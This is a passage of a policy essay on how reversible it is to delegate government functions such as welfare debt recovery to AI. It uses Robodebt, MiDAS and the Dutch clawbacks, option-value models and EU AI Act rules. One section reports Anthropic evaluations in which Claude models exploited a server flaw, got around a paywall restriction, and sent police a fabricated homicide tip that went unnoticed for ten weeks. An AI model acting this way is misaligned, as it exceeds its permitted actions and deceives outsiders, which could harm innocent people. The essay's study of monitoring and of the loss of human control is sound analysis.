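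Robodebt shows how review can fail. In early 2017 Tudge required a manual step before the department calculated a debt by averaging. The scheme kept producing unlawful debts for more than two and a half years because the staff who did this step still had to accept averaging as evidence. Reviewers need the authority to reject the method as well as correct the arithmetic.

A small pilot can catch errors before they cause widespread harm, but only if its results can stop the launch. Human Services finished its pilot in June 2015 and started the full programme on 1 July. The pilot had revealed the problem, and officials later drafted a brief on the results for Campbell. In November, when the programme had been running for months, a manager decided not to send it to her.

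Regular random checks would have provided another chance to catch the errors. If the Michigan agency had re-examined just 20 of the software's fraud findings in the first month, it could have expected about 17 to be wrong, which would have been enough to show that it should stop, even without a precise error rate.

Other proposals would make it harder for agencies to ignore a correction made in a single case. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal publish important decisions and that the departments bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended a body with power to audit automated decisions, and a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman. There is little evidence yet on how well these measures work. Publishing Carney's ruling would at least have let other claimants use it from March 2017, 32 months before the department stopped averaging. A stronger rule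 would require an agency that loses on a point affecting many people to either appeal or apply the ruling to all of them, and to suspend collection from them until it does.

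## Which meaning of "reversible" should guide handing functions to AI?

A government planning to delegate a function can protect its own ability to change its mind, for example by running a pilot whose results can stop the launch. It can also protect the people affected, for example by leaving their money alone while they appeal. Both make the decision more reversible, but a government can do either without the other. An agency might be able to shut a system down reliably at any time, yet the system could still drive someone to suicide in its first week. It is also possible for an agency to be bound by a twenty-year contract for payroll software that never harms anyone.

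### Keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether a government should open a redwood forest to loggers before it knows how much people will value the forest. The government can still allow logging later if it keeps the trees now, but it can't undo logging if it learns that the forest was worth more. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) summarises their conclusion that the government should reduce its estimate of the expected benefits of logging to account for the choice it gives up. Claude Henry, another economist, also published a similar result in 1974. The value of keeping a choice open until you know more is called option value.

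Keeping a choice open has this extra value only if the government is uncertain about costs or benefits and at least one of its alternatives is hard to undo. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adds that there must be an opportunity to learn more, since otherwise the government would face the same uncertainty later.

Officials can leave a forest alone while they study it, but delaying MiDAS for a year would not by itself have revealed that most of its accusations were false. Somebody had to run the software on real files and check the results. They could have done that without harming anyone, by not sending the letters.

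### Losses that nothing can replace

Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because nobody can get time back. Nobody can recover an afternoon of tennis or an extracted wisdom tooth, yet neither calls for special precautions. He thinks people who object that a loss is irreversible usually mean either that it closes off a choice, which is the economists' concern, or that it destroys something people do not value on the same scale as money, such as a species, a friendship or a child.

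Such things can have finite value, but Sunstein objects, much as Goodin does, to treating a sum of money as their equivalent. Option value gives a government a reason to pay a premium for flexibility. The idea of an irreplaceable loss changes what officials have to consider before they choose a policy, but it doesn't determine which one they should choose.

A later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018), adds that outsiders may be unable to tell whether an attempted repair is enough. An official can record that Nora Deceuninck went home to her parents at 12, but only she can judge how much of the loss her return repaired.

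Caution can cause irreversible losses too. Sunstein's example is a country that cuts fossil fuel use by building nuclear power stations, which carry permanent risks of their own. If a welfare agency rejected software that could approve valid claims in a day, people might wait three months for staff to approve them, and some could lose their homes in the meantime. They would be harder to identify than the victims of a wrong debt notice, because they would not have received a notice.

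### When removing the cause is not enough

A system shows hysteresis when it does not return to its earlier state after the cause of a change is removed. A piece of iron, for example, can stay magnetised after someone takes the magnet away. It can be demagnetised, but that takes a field in the opposite direction.

Maria, the invented Robodebt claimant, might have kept her flat if the department had not taken A$1,900 from her tax refund. Once she has lost the flat, returning the A$1,900 will not be enough to get her a similar one. She might need A$2,000 for a deposit, A$1,000 for rent in advance and A$500 to move her furniture, as well as a landlord who accepts tenants with a history of arrears. Her housing problem is still reversible, but reversing it would cost A$3,500, nearly twice the amount that might have prevented it.

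Institutions can behave the same way. If an agency replaces its caseworkers with software and later switches the software off, it has to recruit and train new caseworkers, and the people who knew how to train them may have left.

### A system used for two periods

An example shows the value of being able to stop. A government can use a system for two periods. In each period, a sound system gains 10 and a flawed one loses 100. The system has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and the government will know after the first period whether it is.

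If the government cannot stop the system, the expected result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 in each period, or −2 over both. If it can stop after the first period, it still expects to lose 1 in that period. But it will continue only if the system is sound, so the expected result of the second period is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the total is 8. If it also limits the first period to 5 per cent of cases, the expected loss in that period falls to 0.05 and the total rises to 8.95.

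The power to stop adds 10 to the expected total and the limit adds only 0.95, but stopping recovers none of the first period's loss. If the system is flawed, a government that can't stop it loses 200, one that can stop it loses 100, and one that also has the limit loses only 5. The limit adds so little to the expected total because it also prevents most of the first period's gains when the system is sound.

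Other numbers give a different order.

| Assumption changed | No power to stop | Power to stop | Power to stop and a 5 per cent trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 8 | 8.95 |
| A flaw costs 200 per period | −22 | −2 | 8.45 |
| The chance of a flaw is 5 per cent | 9 | 14 | 9.73 |
| The system runs for ten periods | −10 | 80 | 80.95 |
| The trial misses half of all flaws | −2 | 8 | 3.95 |

If a flaw causes a loss of 200 per period, a full launch has an expected total below zero even with the power to stop. The trial makes the system worth trying. Measured against never launching, the trial adds more value than the power to stop does once the loss from a flaw exceeds about 136 per period.

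When the chance of a flaw is 5 per cent, the trial makes the total worse, because the government expects to gain from a full first period and limiting it loses more than it saves. The same is true whenever the chance is below about 9 per cent. Robodebt's pilot had given its planners no reason to think the chance was that low.

A trial is also useless if it doesn't reveal the flaw. Suppose a system will cause a catastrophe for one in 10,000 people. A trial on 5,000 people has about a 61 per cent chance of including no such case. Officials should therefore check whether the decisions are correct instead of waiting for visible harm.

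The safest trial would run the system on real cases while officials kept making the decisions. It would produce no gain or harm in the first period. If it always revealed the flaw, the expected total would be 9, slightly better than for the trial on live cases. However, some effects of a system, such as whether people understand its letters, only appear when it is in use.

Information can be valuable even when waiting for it is only slightly better than launching at once. With a 5 per cent chance of a flaw, a government that waits one period and learns whether the system is sound can expect a benefit of 9.5 from the second period. If it waited and learned nothing, it could expect only 4.5, so the information is worth 5. But launching at once, with no power to stop, would bring 9 over the two periods, so waiting is only 0.5 better. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and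 resource economics*, separates the value of the information from the advantage of waiting, both of which economists had been calling option value. An agency that quoted only the 5 would exaggerate the case for delay.

The example also subtracts losses from gains as if the same person received both, and changing the numbers would not fix this. In the three welfare systems, the expected gains were mostly savings for the government, while the losses fell on people with little money.

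### Can society take authority back?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose control of their institutions without any single dramatic failure. They argue that states and economies have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually replaces people in those roles, governments and companies will have less reason to respond to what people want. Voting and consumer choice might then weaken too. The loss of influence could become permanent even if each step looks sensible.

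On this view, the most important kind of reversibility is society's ability to take back the authority it has delegated. The best argument for this view is that every other repair depends on that ability. If Australia had been unable to stop Robodebt, the scheme would have kept raising false debts while the government refunded old ones. A society that had lost control of its government altogether could not even insist on the refunds.

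The power to stop also becomes more valuable the longer a system runs. In the two-period example, a government that had no power to stop but could restore half of every loss at no cost would expect a total of 8, the same as a government with the power to stop. Over ten periods, the first government would expect 40 and the second 80. If governments intend to delegate functions to AI for decades, the ten-period calculation is the relevant one.

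The weakness of this view is that all three governments could have stopped their systems at any time, yet Australia and the Netherlands didn't for years after the first warnings. The power to stop a system protects people only if officials use it, so it also matters who would tell a government to stop and how long it would take to do so.

### Can the people harmed recover?

A critic of option value might reply that it benefits whoever makes the decision, who is rarely the person harmed by a mistake. What Australian officials learned from Robodebt may help future claimants, but it did not help Jarrad Madgwick. People in a first period suffer the harm, and the information it produces mostly benefits others. Welfare claimants usually have not agreed to this, and they can't avoid it without giving up money they need to live on.

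If restoration is the test, an agency should treat decisions differently depending on what a mistake would do. For example, it could let software approve claims automatically but send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. A wrong approval costs public money, which the government can usually afford to lose, whereas a wrong refusal can lead to someone losing their home. If the test were only whether the agency could switch the software off, it would have no reason to treat approvals and refusals differently, because switching it off stops both kinds of error equally well.

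Applied strictly, this view would prohibit every system that might cause a loss nobody can restore, which includes most public administration, with or without AI. Human officials also cause such losses, as they did in the Dutch clawbacks with little help from software. An AI system should be compared with what would happen without it. If staff wrongly refuse 4 per cent of valid claims and a well-tested AI system would refuse 2 per cent, using the system would halve the number of people wrongly refused, even though the remaining mistakes would be just as hard to repair.

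But the comparison also has to include how errors are distributed across applicants. Staff might make mistakes more or less at random, so someone who applies again has a good chance of being approved, while an AI model might wrongly refuse the same people every time because of something in their records. The average would improve, but those people would be less likely to recover.

### Does harm weaken the power to correct?

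A third position is that the two meanings are connected, because harm can take away what people need to contest a decision. A person challenging a debt needs papers, time, a stable address, perhaps a lawyer, and some belief that complaining will help. Eviction can leave them without the papers or the address, and wage deductions can leave them unable to afford a lawyer. Maria stopped opening her post, and a real person in her position could miss the letter explaining how to appeal.

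That would affect everyone else too, because agencies often learn about errors from the people who challenge them. If an agency made 1,000 wrong decisions a month, 2 per cent of the people affected challenged theirs, and officials acted after 120 challenges, they would act after six months. If early collection left half of the people challenging decisions unable to continue, the agency would receive ten challenges a month instead of 20, and officials would take a year to act. Another 6,000 people would receive wrong decisions during the extra six months.

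Some evidence of lost trust comes from the Dutch case, where children taken from affected families grew up afraid of youth care workers. But nobody appears to have measured how much a wrong decision reduces someone's ability to contest it.

Harm can also make correction more likely. Journalists took an interest, lawyers offered to help and members of parliament demanded an end to collection partly because people were suffering. This probably depends on whether people can find an organisation to take up their case. A tenant who loses her flat may become a test case if she has a legal aid lawyer, but otherwise she may just disappear from the agency's records.

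The ability to take authority back and the ability to restore people should therefore guide different parts of the decision. A government should delegate a function to AI only if it can withdraw it and has given someone outside the agency a way to force it to do so. How well people could recover from a mistake should then determine how many people the government exposes to the system before anyone has checked the results, and whether it acts on a decision before those affected can contest it.

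When protecting claimants and preserving the ability to switch a system off compete for money or attention, the priority should depend on how much has been delegated. Nobody doubted that a minister could switch off a debt-matching program, so protecting claimants deserved priority. If AI ran most of a tax authority, officials might not be able to switch it off, and a mistake that entrenched the system could expose far more people to harm later. Refunds alone, however generous, would then be inadequate protection.

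### Would outsiders still force a reversal?

In all three cases, courts, journalists, parliaments and experienced staff could do their work without the software. People like Terry Carney and Colleen Taylor did not always succeed, but they could recognise a wrong decision without relying on the system that had made it.

That could change if AI also does the checking. Suppose a system makes 1,000 wrong decisions and an independent checker catches 90 per cent of them, so 100 get through. If the checker instead shares a blind spot with the system that hides half of the errors, it will miss those 500 and a tenth of the rest, so 550 get through. Two AI systems could share a blind spot because developers trained them on the same past decisions or built them on the same underlying model.

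Human checkers can have this problem too, as Robodebt's did when they had to accept averaging, so a checker's independence matters more than whether it is human. An AI checker trained differently and run by a different organisation might have done better. It could have re-examined Michigan's 62,784 fraud cases in days instead of months, and a legal charity could use one to find the same mistake in thousands of clients' letters.

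However, better checking would not have solved Australia's main problem, which was that officials ignored warnings. An AI checker that reported to the same officials might only have added another warning. The courts and the press mattered because they could make the government respond.

The loss of trained staff could be harder to overcome. Suppose an agency uses AI to decide 800,000 claims a year. At two hours each, deciding them by hand would take about 1,000 full-time staff. If the agency has kept 100 and can train 300 more each year, returning to human decisions would take three years. Until then, it must either keep using a system it knows to be flawed or leave many claims undecided.

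In the two-period example, if stopping a flawed system costs 50, the value of a full launch with the power to stop falls from 8 to 3. If stopping costs 100, the government saves nothing by stopping, so its legal power to stop is worth nothing and the total returns to −2. A small trial avoids most of this cost because the old staff still do 95 per cent of the work.

Debt recovery was an unusually easy function to stop. When Australia froze its averaged debts, it gave up some revenue, but nobody went hungry. Stopping a system that pays benefits could leave people without food or rent within weeks. The three reversals are therefore weak evidence of whether governments could withdraw AI from functions people depend on every day.

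An AI model's wrong decisions might also be harder to cancel, because the model may go wrong for different reasons in different files, whereas Australia's averaged debts all had the same fault. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's main AI law, warns that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, and gives applications for public benefits as an example of where this matters. A government could still run a corrected model on all the old files, but it would have to trust the new model more than the old one.

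### A false tip that nobody noticed

The victims of the three welfare systems eventually learned that the government wanted their money, but AI systems can also make mistakes that give nobody a reason to complain. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several examples involving its Claude models. In some cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or got around a restriction to get data that required payment. In another, it submitted a form to the police.

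On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. It claimed to recall someone near the scene "matching the description", although the page contained no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

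The tip did little damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. But Anthropic did not find it in its own logs until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). On 7 October the company told the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

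Once Anthropic knew, it could easily withdraw live internet access, and it did so for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact", which seems right for the tip. But that outcome depended on a spam filter Anthropic did not control. If the tip had reached a detective, the police might have questioned an innocent person long before anyone at the company read the log.

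This was one incident in a test, not in a public function that a government had delegated, and Anthropic chose to disclose it. It is better evidence about detection than about harm, because the company had a record of what the model did and still took ten weeks to notice. A model that did 1,000 tasks a day and made one false submission in every 10,000 tasks would make about seven in that time. An agency using AI this way could not rely on complaints, so it would need to check a sample of the AI's actions every day.

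### What current rules require

Environmental law has dealt with irreversible harm for longer than AI law has. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" before they go ahead with a project. Sunstein notes that courts have required this discussion while it can still affect the decision. The law does not forbid such commitments. If Robodebt had needed a similar statement, officials might have made it as misleading as the proposal they sent to cabinet, but they would at least have had to write down what would happen to someone who could not pay.

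US courts can also pause a programme before trial, but a claimant normally has to show that irreparable harm is likely. Judges usually treat lost money as reparable, since a later judgment can return it. That makes sense for a company with savings, but if someone loses their home because they went without a month's wages, repaying the wages later doesn't undo that loss.

The EU's AI Act is stricter about what counts as reversible. The European Commission can add uses of AI to a list of high-risk systems, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* reproduces the criteria it must consider. One is how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed, but the Commission may not treat an outcome as easily reversible if it harms health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission must also disregard claims for damages when it considers existing remedies. Under these criteria, a government could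 not defend a dangerous system by promising to compensate its victims.

This is close to making restoration the test, but the criteria govern only which uses join the list, not what a welfare agency may do to a particular claimant. They are also crude, because a wrongful debt that an agency cancels within a day and one that leads to a child's placement could both count as harm to fundamental rights, and so as not easily reversible. Distinguishing them requires other criteria, such as the severity of the harm and the imbalance of power.

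The list already covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act requires such systems to have risk management, records and oversight by people who can override or stop them. These duties mainly protect the ability to stop a system, and they do not require an agency to wait for an appeal before it collects a disputed debt.

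Most of the duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for welfare systems until 2 December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by the time of the update. Without the standards, companies and agencies would have found it harder to show that they complied, so the delay had a practical justification. But it also left claimants without the new protections for another 16 months.

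Older systems have even longer to comply. A system intended for public authorities and put into service before December 2027 has until 2 August 2030 to meet the duties, unless its design changes significantly. A welfare system launched in November 2027 could therefore run for almost 33 months without meeting them, longer than the 23 months in which MiDAS made its accusations. Other laws apply in the meantime, including EU data protection law, which restricts decisions made entirely by software.

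The Act may also fail to cover systems as simple as Robodebt, because it defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. The Dutch risk model, which learned from past applications, would almost certainly qualify. Robodebt, which divided a year's wages by 26, probably would not, although it produced false debts for hundreds of thousands of people.
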